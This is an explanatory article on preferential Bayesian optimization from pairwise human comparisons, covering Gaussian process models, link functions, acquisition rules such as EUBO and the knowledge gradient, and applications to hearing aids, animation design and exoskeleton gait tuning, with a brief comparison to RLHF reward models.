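# Preferential Bayesian optimization with human raters, and its limits for AI alignment

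## How a machine learns settings from comparisons

Preferential Bayesian optimization (PBO) is a method for finding the best setting of a system when the only data available are a person's judgments of which of two settings is better. A statistical model estimates how much the person would like each possible setting, including untried ones, and an algorithm uses those estimates to choose the next pair to show. PBO is a form of Bayesian optimization, which engineers use to tune things that are slow or expensive to test, such as a robot's gait. Ordinary Bayesian optimization needs a numerical score from each test instead of a comparison.

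Someone wearing a hearing aid in a noisy café may dislike the sound and have no idea how to fix it. The manufacturer Widex sells an app for this situation, SoundSense Learn, which its own researchers describe in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021). The app adjusts the amplification of bass, middle and treble in 13 steps each, which makes 2,197 settings and more than 2.4 million possible pairs. The wearer cannot give each setting a reliable score, and a clinician would have to translate a complaint such as "tinny" into amplification levels. But the wearer can listen to two settings and say which sounds better. The app asks for at most 24 such comparisons.

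The method works for most people and for some aspects of sound. In an early blind test, eight of ten participants reached settings that they significantly preferred to the hearing aid's baseline. The search never converged for the other two, which Balling and colleagues attributed to unsystematic preferences. Two later laboratory studies both found a clear gain in basic audio quality and none in speech clarity, but only one found a gain in listening comfort. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024), an independent review, reports much the same.

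People cannot give marks out of ten consistently, as Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) explain in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*. Different people give the same example different marks, a person's scale drifts during a session, and the first few examples influence all the later marks. Comparing two examples side by side avoids most of these problems and takes less effort, although consistent marks would carry more information than a choice between two.

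The person who compares settings is the *rater*, and one comparison between two settings is a *duel*. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which gave PBO its name, took the word "duel" from earlier work on choosing among a fixed list of options. The method assumes that the rater's answers depend on a *latent utility*, an unobserved number f(x) that measures how good setting x is to that rater. If x* is the best setting, the *regret* of using x is f(x*) − f(x), the utility lost by not using the best one. Researchers report regret either for a single step or summed over all steps. The sum matters when the rater has to experience every bad setting on the way to a good one. The *acquisition function* is the score the algorithm uses to decide which settings to show next.

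### A distribution over functions

Before the first duel there are no data about this wearer, but it is reasonable to assume that neighbouring settings should have similar utilities, since one extra step of treble will hardly change how good the sound is. A *Gaussian process* (GP) expresses this assumption mathematically. It is a probability distribution over functions, so each draw is a whole curve or, with three controls, a landscape of utilities, rather than a single number. By definition, the utilities at any finite list of settings follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

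Two ingredients specify a GP. One is the mean function, which PBO papers usually set to zero everywhere. The other is the *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the utilities at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2θ²))

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two settings and θ is the *lengthscale*, the distance over which utilities stay similar. If the lengthscale is 6 decibels, the utilities of two settings 4 decibels apart have a correlation of 0.80. At 12 decibels the correlation is 0.14, and at 18 it is 0.01, so knowing the utility of one setting is practically no help in predicting the other's.

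A lot hangs on this number. With a long lengthscale the functions roll slowly, and a single answer shifts the estimates over a wide region. If the rater's true preferences have a narrow peak, the model will smooth it away. With a short lengthscale each answer affects only its immediate surroundings, and the search comes close to trying settings one at a time. Many implementations fit a separate lengthscale for each parameter. If the one for bass comes out very long, moving the bass control barely changes the predicted utility, and bass effectively drops out of the problem. (The tutorial by Brochu and colleagues has this the wrong way round and attributes the effect to a small value.)

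Software normally estimates the lengthscale from the data, which is difficult early on, when there is very little. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends placing a prior distribution over the lengthscale to keep it within a sensible range. The paper reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization on real hardware, mostly with numerical scores, and all but one used a GP.

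### From a utility gap to a probability

A GP describes utilities, and the rater supplies only winners and losers. Something has to connect the two. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from a perfect rater, who picks a over b whenever f(a) is at least f(b). They then add noise. On each presentation the rater's impression of a is f(a) plus a random Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the impression of b is f(b) plus an independent error of the same size, and the rater picks whichever impression is higher. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2 σ, so

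P(a preferred to b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A formula that turns a difference in utility into a probability of being preferred is a *link function*, and this one is the *probit* link. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published the underlying idea in 1927. Chu and Ghahramani's contribution was to put a GP behind it, so that f could take almost any smooth shape.

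The usual alternative is the *logistic* link, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b))))

González and colleagues use the logistic form, and *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) sets the two side by side. For everyday gaps there is little to choose between them:

| Utility gap f(a) − f(b) | Probit, σ = 1 | Logistic |
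| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 55% |
| 1 | 76% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% |

The probit and logistic formulas diverge when the gap in utility is large. At a gap of 6, the probit formula predicts that the worse setting wins about once in 90,000 duels, and the logistic formula about once in 400. An accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair therefore distorts a probit model more, because only a large change in the estimated utilities can make that answer plausible.

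The top options in the table are nearly tied. A rater who prefers a to b 56% of the time is close to guessing, and by ordinary statistical standards it would take several hundred repeats of that one duel to establish that a is better. No method can settle such near-ties from a few dozen answers, but it rarely needs to, since choosing the wrong option gives a regret of only 0.2.

Both formulas rest on assumptions about the rater. *DT-PBO* (2025), which replaces the GP with a decision tree, states two that are standard in GP preference models: the noise is equally large for every pair, and each answer is independent of the others given the utilities. A third assumption is that one number per setting is enough to represent the rater's preferences. Tasnim and colleagues describe a study in which 20 people with hearing loss compared two amplification programs. Across all sounds, they liked the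 two equally, but they favoured one for understanding speech and the other for comfort. A utility function represents preferences under a particular criterion, so a rater who switches criteria halfway through will look noisy. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers richer models, including some for raters who cannot discern small differences and some with several conflicting utilities.

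### What one answer changes

A single duel shows how this works. Let a and b be hearing-aid settings at opposite ends of the treble range, 18 decibels apart, and let c be the same as a with 4 decibels more bass. With the 6-decibel lengthscale from above, c has a correlation of 0.8 with a, while b has almost no correlation with either. Before any duel, each of the three utilities has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The wearer hears a and b, with σ = 1, and picks a.

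The difference f(a) − f(b) has a prior variance of 2, one unit from each setting. The rater's two errors add another 2. The difference the rater perceives therefore has variance 4 and standard deviation 2, and the answer "a" means only that this difference was positive. A zero-mean bell curve with standard deviation 2, restricted to its positive half, has a mean of about 1.60. Half of the variance came from real utility and half from noise, so the expected value of f(a) − f(b) is half of that mean, or 0.80. By symmetry, the estimates for a and b move equally far in opposite directions, so the posterior means (the averages after taking the answer into account) are +0.40 for a and −0.40 for b.

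Nobody has listened to c, but its utility has a correlation of 0.8 with that of a, so its posterior mean rises to 0.8 × 0.40 = +0.32. Under the model, c now has a 65% chance of beating b, and a has a 67% chance of beating b again. The posterior mean of a setting far from both a and b would stay at zero.

The uncertainty shrinks only slightly, with the standard deviation falling from 1 to 0.92 for a and from 1 to 0.95 for c. A single answer is weak evidence, but it also tells us something about nearby settings, so 24 answers can be enough for 2,197 settings. González and colleagues likewise found that modelling the correlations between settings was the key to needing fewer duels.

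### The Laplace approximation

The arithmetic above was easy because there was only one duel. In general, the posterior distribution is the GP prior multiplied by one link-function factor for every answer so far. If the rater gave numerical scores with Gaussian noise, each factor would be a bell curve in the utilities. A product of bell curves is also a bell curve, so the posterior would have a short formula. A probit factor is S-shaped. When the rater prefers a, multiplying the bell curve for f(a) − f(b) by this factor leaves the right side almost unchanged and reduces the left side, where b is better. The result is lopsided, so it is not Gaussian, and after a few dozen overlapping duels its mean and spread have no simple formula.

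Chu and Ghahramani deal with this by the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the lopsided distribution with the bell curve that fits it best at its peak. First the computer finds the most probable set of utilities, by minimizing

S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(z) + ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

The sum runs over all duels, z is the winner's utility minus the loser's, divided by √2 σ, f is the list of utilities at the settings shown so far, and K is the matrix of kernel values between those settings. The first term penalizes utilities that make the observed answers improbable. The second penalizes utilities that are improbable under the prior, such as very different values at neighbouring settings. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, so a standard descent method cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. The approximate posterior is the Gaussian centred at the minimum of S, with the curvature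 that S has there. Sharper curvature means that the answers and the prior together determine the utilities more precisely. The kernel then extends the estimates to settings that no rater has seen, as it did for c.

In the one-duel example, the Laplace approximation puts a, b and c at +0.36, −0.36 and +0.29, where the exact means are +0.40, −0.40 and +0.32. Its values are slightly too close to zero because it uses the peak of the distribution, which differs from the mean when the distribution is lopsided. It puts the chance that a wins the rematch at 65% instead of 67%. Errors of that size hardly matter for choosing the next question. More accurate methods exist. DT-PBO lists expectation propagation and random sampling from the exact posterior, and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) mentions variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution by optimization. But the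 2005 method is still in use. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) uses it essentially unchanged and describes GPs on pairwise answers as the standard model in the field.

Menn and colleagues also point out that with duels, a GP's remaining uncertainty depends on the results as well as on which settings were tested. With numerical scores, it depends only on the settings. When a heavy favourite wins a duel, the curvature barely changes, so the uncertainty stays almost the same. An upset changes it much more. To predict how informative a duel will be, an algorithm must therefore calculate the effect of both possible outcomes and weight them by their probabilities.

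### The loop

Put together, PBO repeats a short cycle:

1. Show the rater a pair of settings and record the answer. The first pair or pairs are random or fixed in advance.
2. Recompute the posterior over f from all the answers so far.
3. Find the pair with the highest acquisition score, and go back to step 1.

The cycle stops when the allotted questions run out or the model predicts little further improvement. A sensible final choice is the setting with the highest posterior mean. SoundSense Learn follows this pattern, but the wearer also indicates how strongly they prefer A or B, which yields more information per answer than a bare choice.

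Step 3 can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Brochu and colleagues asked five people to find a target image among 38 rendered materials. In each round, they saw two images and picked the one that looked more like the target. One of the two was always the current favourite. When the computer chose the other at random, the search took 18.4 rounds on average. Choosing the image with the most uncertain utility was hardly better, at 17.9. An acquisition function that weighed how much each image might improve on the favourite cut the average to 8.6. Finding the best image takes far fewer comparisons than learning the utility of all the images. The study was small and its task was artificial, since real users seldom have the target in front of them, but the difference was large.

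### Utility without units

Comparisons, however many there are, determine the utility f only up to a shift and a scale. Adding 10 to the utility of every setting leaves every difference f(a) − f(b) unchanged, so the predicted probabilities don't change either. Multiplying all the utilities and σ by 3 also leaves the ratio inside the probit formula unchanged. The modeller therefore sets the shift and scale by convention, for instance with a zero-mean prior and σ = 1.

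Neither change alters which setting comes top, so both are harmless for picking the best setting, but a utility of 2.3 means nothing on its own. A gap of 1 between two settings means that this rater, at this noise level, prefers the higher one 76% of the time, which may reflect a strong preference in an erratic rater or a faint one in a very steady rater. If two raters each have a gap of 1 between the same two settings, they may still not care equally, so adding up utilities across people requires a further assumption that their comparisons cannot supply. Regret has the same problem. Researchers can calculate it exactly in simulations, where they wrote the true f themselves, but with a human rater they have to rely on indirect checks, such as blind comparisons against a baseline.

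### The same link function in language-model training

The logistic link has a second, much larger use in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models to give answers that people like. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until the logistic function of the difference between two such numbers matches the raters' choices. The reward model plays the role that the GP plays in PBO. PBO returns one setting, whereas RLHF uses the reward model to train a *policy*, here the language model itself, to produce answers that score highly. Tasnim and colleagues describe a similar approach for hearing aids, in which a neural network learned a reward from 210 pairs of sound clips with human feedback, and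 reinforcement learning then used that reward to set the aid's sound compression. Five people with mild to moderate hearing loss tested the result and preferred it to the standard prescription. An ordinary reward model gives its score without the uncertainty that a GP attaches to every estimate, and the policy trained against it may produce answers unlike any that the raters compared.

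## Choosing the next pair to show

A PBO algorithm has to choose its questions well because it gets only a few dozen answers. In the test with rendered materials, *expected improvement*, a rule that weighs possible improvements on the favourite, clearly beat a rule that picked the most uncertain image. Much of the later work on PBO adapts expected improvement or corrects its faults.

The favourite is the setting with the highest posterior mean, μ*, among those the rater has already seen. An untried setting x improves on it by f(x) − μ*, or by zero if that difference is negative. The expected improvement of x is the average of this improvement over the GP's distribution for f(x). It can be high because the estimated utility of x is high, or because the estimate is so uncertain that x may turn out to be excellent.

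*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) also compared the two rules on simulated raters who never made a mistake. The utility functions had several local peaks and two, four or six parameters, and each search ran for 50 duels. With two parameters, expected improvement had a smaller error after 20 duels than the uncertainty rule had after 50. With six, neither rule came close to the best setting, and Brochu and colleagues thought that more than 50 questions would be too many to ask a real user.

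### The animation gallery

The next application was animated smoke, in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010). Their smoke generator had 12 continuous parameters, such as the radius and speed of rings of swirling air and the scale of the random turbulence, and even its developers found it hard to set. The user saw a gallery of four animations at a time, gave preferences among them, and could also fix a parameter or narrow its range by hand. To fill the four windows, the software took the setting with the highest expected improvement, reduced the GP's uncertainty as though the user had already judged that setting, and searched again for the next one.

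A single session gives too few answers to fit a lengthscale for every parameter, so the software carried its estimates over from one session to the next. In one set of tests, users saw a target animation made by an expert and tried to reproduce it:

| Interface | Parameters to find | Rounds | Animations viewed | Distance from target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One animation at a time, with a numerical rating | 4 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |
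| Pairs, lengthscales set by an expert | 4 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, lengthscales learned from earlier sessions | 4 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Four at once, learned lengthscales | 4 | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |
| Four at once, plus manual limits | 12 | 5.4 | 19.1 | 1.23 |
| Sliders only, expert user | 12 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.91 |
| Sliders only, novices | 12 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 2.02 |

Pairwise comparison with learned lengthscales required half as many animations as ratings did. The average error was 0.31 for ratings and 0.36 for the better of the two pairwise versions, and both varied widely between sessions, so these figures don't support Brochu and colleagues' conclusion that ratings were also less accurate. Showing four animations at once gave the smallest error but required more viewing.

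The 12-parameter results look much weaker when compared with the distance between random points. The study rescaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so two random points are about 0.8 apart with 4 parameters and about 1.4 apart with 12. An error of 0.22 with 4 parameters is a clear success, but 1.23 with 12 is only a little better than chance. However, users stopped when the smoke looked close enough, and quite different parameters may produce similar smoke. The sliders-only test for novices ended after three sessions because the participants were so frustrated.

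In another experiment, users searched for an animation they had imagined. Fifteen sessions started from the usual flat prior mean. Fifteen later sessions used a prior mean fitted to the earlier ones, so the search began with an estimate of which regions people tend to like. The average number of rounds fell from 11.25 to 6.5, and users' ratings of how closely the result matched what they had imagined rose from 6.6 to 7.4 out of 10. Some of the gain could come from practice, since the sessions with the fitted prior all came second. Still, the drop in rounds is large, and both sets of sessions used the same acquisition function.

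### The chance of beating a random rival

Expected improvement can be too greedy and keep testing small variations on an early favourite. González and colleagues tried to avoid this by borrowing from research on duels among a fixed list of options. Their method models duel results directly, in three steps.

1. **Model the pairs.** The GP takes a whole pair as its input, and its output, passed through the logistic link, is π(x, x′), the probability that x beats x′. Similar pairs should have similar results, so one answer is also informative about neighbouring duels. With d parameters per setting, this GP has 2d inputs. (A model of this kind can also represent circular preferences, which no single utility function can.)

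2. **Score each setting.** The *Copeland score* of x is the share of all rivals that x would beat more often than not. González and colleagues use a soft version, the average of π(x, x′) over every possible rival x′. In other words, it is the chance that x beats a rival picked at random.

3. **Choose the duel.** *Dueling Thompson sampling* draws one random function from the GP's posterior and computes the soft Copeland score of every setting as if that function were the truth. The top scorer becomes the first member of the pair. Its opponent is the setting for which the model is least certain of the probability that the first one wins.

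If three settings have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then under the logistic link the best one beats the middle one 73% of the time and the worst one 88% of the time. Its soft Copeland score is the average of the two, 81%. The other two settings score 50% and 19%. If preferences follow a utility function, the setting with the highest score always has the highest utility, so the software can find the best setting by looking for the one that wins most often. It can't try every rival in a continuous space, so it averages over a random sample of them.

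The random draw in step 3 balances exploration and exploitation without extra tuning. After ten duels, the functions that fit the answers differ widely, and so do the settings they score highest. After 150 duels, the functions are mostly similar, and the first setting in the pair is nearly always close to the best one.

The result of a duel can be hard to predict because the two settings are almost equally good, or because there is too little data to estimate the probability that one beats the other. More data helps only in the second case, so an algorithm that always chose the least predictable duel could get stuck on a pair of nearly equal settings. González and colleagues therefore choose the opponent based on the uncertainty about the probability itself. Once there is plenty of evidence that the probability is near 50%, this uncertainty is low and the algorithm selects a different duel.

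The weak point of this approach is the average over rivals, which the software has to recompute for every candidate setting. The space of rivals also grows quickly with the number of parameters. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) judge the approach intractable even for a moderate number of parameters. Their own method uses the utility of single settings instead.

### The expected utility of the better option

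The *expected utility of the best option* (EUBO) scores a pair by the average utility of whichever setting turns out to be better. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for a related problem. Astudillo and colleagues applied it to PBO and extended it to questions with q options, calling the extended version qEUBO. For two options, EUBO has an exact formula.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the utilities of the two settings, with posterior means μ₁ and μ₂. Whichever is larger, the maximum equals f₂ plus the amount, if any, by which f₁ exceeds it:

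max(f₁, f₂) = f₂ + max(f₁ − f₂, 0)

The average of f₂ is μ₂. The difference f₁ − f₂ has a normal distribution with mean Δ = μ₁ − μ₂ and some standard deviation s, so it can be written as Δ + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. It is positive when Z is greater than −Δ/s. Averaging Δ over that region gives Δ times the probability of being in it, which is ΔΦ(Δ/s). Averaging sZ over the same region gives sφ(Δ/s), where φ is the standard normal density. Therefore

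EUBO = E[max(f₁, f₂)] = μ₂ + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s)

Suppose there are two candidate pairs. The first has means of 1.0 and 0.9 with s = 0.2, so both settings look good and the estimate of the gap between them is fairly precise. Here Δ/s = 0.5, and the score is 0.9 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 1.04. The second pair has means of 1.0 and 0.5 with s = 1.5, so its second setting looks worse, but the estimate of the gap is very uncertain. Here Δ/s = 0.33, and the score is 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.57 = 1.38, so the algorithm shows the rater the second pair.

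EUBO's score depends on the means as well as the uncertainty. If both means in the second pair were lower by 1, its score would fall to 0.38, and the algorithm would choose the first pair. EUBO therefore avoids the fault of the pure uncertainty rule, which asks raters about settings that nobody is likely to want.

The EUBO score also has a justification in decision theory. Suppose only one question remains, the rater never errs, and the algorithm must recommend a setting after the answer. If it recommends the winner, the rater receives the better of the two options, and the average utility is the EUBO score. A third setting might be an even better recommendation, so the question is worth at least its EUBO score. For any question, the algorithm would have a setting to recommend after each of the two answers. A duel between those two recommendations has an EUBO score at least as high as the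 value of the original question. No question is therefore worth more than the highest EUBO score, and the pair with that score is the best last question to ask. Astudillo and colleagues prove this for any number of options. The result covers only one step, so the best last question may not be the best way to start a long series.

### Why ordinary expected improvement can stall

Before EUBO, a common shortcut was to apply the version of expected improvement that engineers use for testing several settings in parallel to duels without changing it. It averages the amount by which the better option exceeds the current favourite's mean utility, counting zero when neither does. Early in a search, it picks much the same pairs as EUBO. Later, the rater has compared the favourite with many other options, so the model's estimate of its utility is precise. Including the favourite in a duel then adds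 nothing to the expected improvement, so the algorithm stops showing it. That would be sensible with numerical scores, because measuring the favourite again would be a waste, but in duels, comparing a new option with the favourite is the main way to find out whether the new option is better.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that this can block the search forever. In a version of their example, a favourite with a known utility of 0 competes with two newcomers. There is a 30% chance that both newcomers are better, with utilities of 1 and 0.5 in an unknown order, and a 70% chance that both are worse, at −0.5 and −1. Expected improvement gives the duel between the newcomers a score of 0.30 and a duel between the favourite and either newcomer 0.225. It therefore keeps choosing the duel between the newcomers, and the answers never show whether either beats the favourite. The algorithm recommends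 the favourite every time, with an average regret of 0.30 that more questions cannot reduce. EUBO gives the duel between the newcomers −0.05 and a duel with the favourite 0.225, so it chooses to compare a newcomer with the favourite.

This situation is common in practice because people usually start from a setting that already works. Astudillo and colleagues simulated it with a seven-parameter test function and initial duels that compared one near-optimal setting with random others. Expected improvement's regret stalled, while qEUBO's fell steadily.

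### How qEUBO performed with simulated raters

The main experiments used six problems with four to seven parameters. Three were standard mathematical test functions, and three came from real data: the design of a car cab, people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animated fire. For the fire, people made 100 comparisons of random animations, and a model fitted to their answers served as the rater. Each search used four random questions per parameter, followed by 150 chosen ones. The researchers repeated the search 100 times for the sushi and fire problems and 50 times for the rest, and measured the regret of the setting the model would recommend.

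With two options per question and a moderate amount of noise, qEUBO had the lowest regret on every problem except the car cab. Parallel expected improvement generally came second and a form of Thompson sampling third. An information-based method, which chooses the question expected to reveal the most about the best setting, did worse and was the slowest, at 13 to 25 seconds per question. qEUBO took 7 to 12 seconds, and the software could hide much of that delay by preparing for each possible answer while the rater decides.

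Offering four options instead of two reduced regret faster for all the methods tested, most of all for qEUBO. Increasing the number from four to six helped only a little more. Each question counted the same in these simulations however many options it contained, but users of the animation gallery had to watch every clip.

To test inconsistent raters, Astudillo and colleagues took random pairs from the best 1% of settings and adjusted the noise until the simulated rater picked the worse option 10, 20 or 30% of the time. They ran this test on a mathematical function and on the fire and sushi problems. These error rates apply to near-ties, so the same rater would make fewer mistakes on easier pairs. All the methods got worse as the noise rose, but qEUBO stayed ahead at all three levels, with its largest lead at 10%.

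A theorem in the same paper helps explain the shrinking lead. If the rater follows the logistic link with the utility gap divided by a noise level λ, the question that qEUBO picks is worth at most λC less than the best question put to an error-free rater. The constant C depends only on the number of options and is about 0.28 for two.

That constant comes from the rater's mistakes. When the gap between two options is t times λ, a rater picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + eᵗ) and loses tλ. The average loss is small when the gap is tiny, because each mistake loses little, and when the gap is big, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at 0.28λ, when t is about 1.28. With a consistent rater, λ is close to zero and the pair qEUBO chooses is practically the best one available. As λ grows, the guarantee weakens in proportion. A smaller lead for qEUBO would then be unsurprising, but the theorem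 doesn't prove that the lead must shrink, because it only limits how much qEUBO can lose.

These tests favour the method because the simulated raters err exactly as the logistic model assumes and answer far more questions than most people would. A seven-parameter search used 28 random questions and 150 chosen ones, while the hearing-aid app used 24 in total.

### A limit on total regret

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that the regret of qEUBO's final recommendation falls towards zero, under technical conditions and for a finite list of settings. The proof does not cover how bad the settings shown to the rater during the search can be. *Principled Optimistic Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (POP-BO), which Wenjie Xu and colleagues published in 2024, bounds the total regret over the whole search.

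*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the procedure. Each duel compares the new setting from the previous duel with the setting that has the highest *upper confidence bound* on its probability of winning, which is the highest probability still plausible given the answers so far. This choice is deliberately optimistic. If the optimism is justified, the rater gets a better setting, and otherwise the answer lowers the bound and the search moves elsewhere. Because one option is reused, each duel requires only one new result.

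The guarantee assumes that the answers follow the logistic link and that the settings lie in a bounded region. It also assumes that the utility function is smooth in the sense defined by a known kernel, with a known limit on its complexity. After T duels, the total regret then grows no faster than

(Γ(T) × T)^(3/4)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Γ(T) is the largest amount of information that T observations could provide about the utility function. It depends on the kernel and rises with the number of parameters.

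The bound on average regret per duel shrinks to zero only if Γ(T) grows more slowly than the cube root of T, as it does for very smooth functions. Even if Γ(T) did not grow at all, the bound would shrink only in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it would take 16 times as many duels. The bound is therefore of little use for planning a session of 24 questions, though it is reassuring about the long run.

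Menn and colleagues raised a more practical objection in June 2026. They write that POP-BO relies on direct function values to select its hyperparameters, the quantities that define the model, such as the lengthscale. A rater who can only compare settings can't provide these values, so Menn and colleagues consider the method inapplicable when comparisons are the only data. The theorem still holds because it takes the kernel as given, but a user has to get the kernel from somewhere else. One possible way is to learn the lengthscales from earlier users' comparisons, as was done for the animation gallery.

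At least two PBO methods have regret guarantees, though Menn and colleagues say POP-BO is the only one they know of. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* describes another, by Pásztor and colleagues, whose total regret grows no faster than Γ(T) × √T times a constant that can be large. For some common kernels, Γ(T) grows too fast for this bound to be informative, and POP-BO's bound requires even slower growth.

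### Looking one answer ahead

EUBO assumes the rater's next answer will be right. The *knowledge gradient* is the expected increase in the highest posterior mean after the rater answers, allowing for the chance that the answer is wrong.

The two pairs from the EUBO example show the difference. Suppose the rater's noise adds a variance of 1 to the perceived gap, and the final choice must be one of the two settings in the pair. In the first pair, with means of 1.0 and 0.9 and s = 0.2, a win for the weaker setting would only reduce the favourite's lead from 0.10 to about 0.07. The algorithm would recommend the favourite whatever the rater said, so asking has no value, although the gain under EUBO is 0.04. In the second pair, a win for the weaker setting would turn the favourite's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.7 and change the recommendation. The expected utility after asking is 1.28, a gain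 of 0.28, compared with 0.38 under EUBO.

Researchers had long considered this calculation intractable for duels, because the posterior after an answer isn't Gaussian. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Kaiwen Wu and Jacob Gardner showed in early 2026 that it has an exact formula under the probit link. The answer "a" means simply that f(a) − f(b) plus Gaussian noise came out positive, and statisticians already know the mean of a Gaussian variable under a condition of that kind. For any setting x, the new mean after a win for a is

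μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov[f(x), f(a) − f(b)] / v

where v is the standard deviation of the perceived gap, noise included, and τ is the expected gap divided by v. The hearing-aid example in the previous section was a special case: with τ = 0 and v = 2, the formula gives the same +0.40 for a and +0.32 for its neighbour c. The algorithm works out the best new mean for each of the two possible answers, weights them by their probabilities, and looks for the pair with the highest total. Only this look ahead is exact. The GP that summarizes the earlier answers is still an approximation.

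(Wu and Gardner describe EUBO as a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when the answers are noisy. The two pairs above are counterexamples, since EUBO scores both of them higher. The bound does hold for a rater who never errs.)

Wu and Gardner compared the rules on six test functions with two to seven parameters. Each search started with four duels per parameter and continued for 100 more, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. With a 10% error rate among the best 1% of settings, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, expected improvement and random choice on every function but one. At 30%, it still beat nearly all its competitors. A numerically more stable version of expected improvement was competitive with both EUBO and the knowledge gradient, even though nobody had adapted it to duels. That fits the earlier finding that the pairs it selects at first resemble EUBO's. The proof that it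 can stall applies when the favourite's utility is already known precisely, which may not happen within 100 duels.

The knowledge gradient did slightly worse than EUBO in a case study on the two-parameter Levy function, a standard test problem, with a simulated rater that made no errors. After 50 questions both methods had found the right region, and the remaining regret was 0.0182 for EUBO and 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. By then, both options in EUBO's pairs were very close to the estimated peak, while the knowledge gradient kept placing its options some distance apart on either side of it. The knowledge gradient assumed a noise level of 1, at which the result of comparing near-identical settings is almost random. The rater's actual noise level was zero, so the close comparisons that the knowledge gradient avoided would have been reliable.

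The difference in regret is tiny, and EUBO's advantage depended on a rater who could detect any difference, however small. A person comparing two almost identical sounds or clips of smoke could not do that, so the wider spacing would probably suit them better. But the case does show that the exact calculation, unlike EUBO, depends on assuming the right noise level, and at the start of a session nobody knows how consistent the rater will be.

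## Fitting a walking exoskeleton to its wearer

Atalante is a motorized frame that straps onto a person's legs and does the walking for them. Its maker, Wandercraft, built it with 12 powered joints for people whose legs can't carry them. Engineers compute its walking patterns, or *gaits*, in advance and store them in a library, because finding joint movements that keep the machine and its wearer upright takes a long calculation. They then need to find out which stored gait a particular wearer finds comfortable. With other exoskeletons, engineers often look for the setting at which the wearer burns the least energy. Atalante's wearer doesn't have to put any effort into walking, so energy use is a poor guide to comfort, but the wearer can say whether one walk felt better than the last.

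Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, introduced CoSpar, a search method based on such answers. It uses Thompson sampling, so the wearer tries whichever gait ranks highest in a random draw from the GP's posterior. Wearers had trouble remembering more than two walks, so each question compared the latest gait with the one before it. Three able-bodied people used CoSpar to tune their step length, with 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. After 20 walks, each person blindly tried the gaits that the model had ranked at the top, middle and bottom, and all three people ranked them in the same order as the model. One of them then tuned two parameters at once, with similar success.

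### One line at a time

CoSpar computes a posterior for every setting on a grid. With m points for each of d parameters, the grid has m^d settings. The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of settings, and the software has to invert it between walks. At ten points per parameter, two parameters give 100 settings and 10,000 entries, while six give a million settings and a trillion entries, which would fill about 8 terabytes. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, timed CoSpar and found it inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five or more.

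The obstacle was computing time, and more answers from the wearer would not have helped. The Laplace approximation only needs the utilities of settings that the wearer has already compared. CoSpar needed the whole grid because its random function had to give every candidate a value before the software could pick the highest. The successor, LineCoSpar, shortens the list of candidates:

1. Take the setting with the highest posterior mean and draw a line through it in a random direction.
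2. Place m evenly spaced candidates on the line, and add every setting that is already in the data.
3. Compute the posterior for this short list only, and use Thompson sampling to pick the next gait.
4. Ask whether that gait was better or worse than the preceding one.

In round t, the list holds at most m + 2(t − 1) settings, regardless of the number of parameters. With ten candidates on the line (m = 10), the limit is 68 settings at the thirtieth walk.

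A random line usually changes all the parameters together. Unless the current best setting is already at a local peak, almost any line through it leads uphill in one direction, at least for a short distance. But with six parameters, the slope along a random line is on average only about a third of the steepest slope available. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) later simulated a line search and an unrestricted search, both choosing duels by EUBO score. The unrestricted search had lower regret on all four test functions, though it also used a different kernel and link function.

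### Suggestions from the wearer

After each walk, the wearer can also give *coactive feedback* by suggesting a change, such as a slightly longer step. In CoSpar, a suggestion moved the step length by 10% or 20% of its range. In LineCoSpar, the wearer names a parameter, a direction and an amount. The software records the suggested gait as the winner of a duel against the gait just walked. The wearer hasn't felt the suggested gait, so this preference is a prediction, and CoSpar lets the researcher give it less weight than a real comparison.

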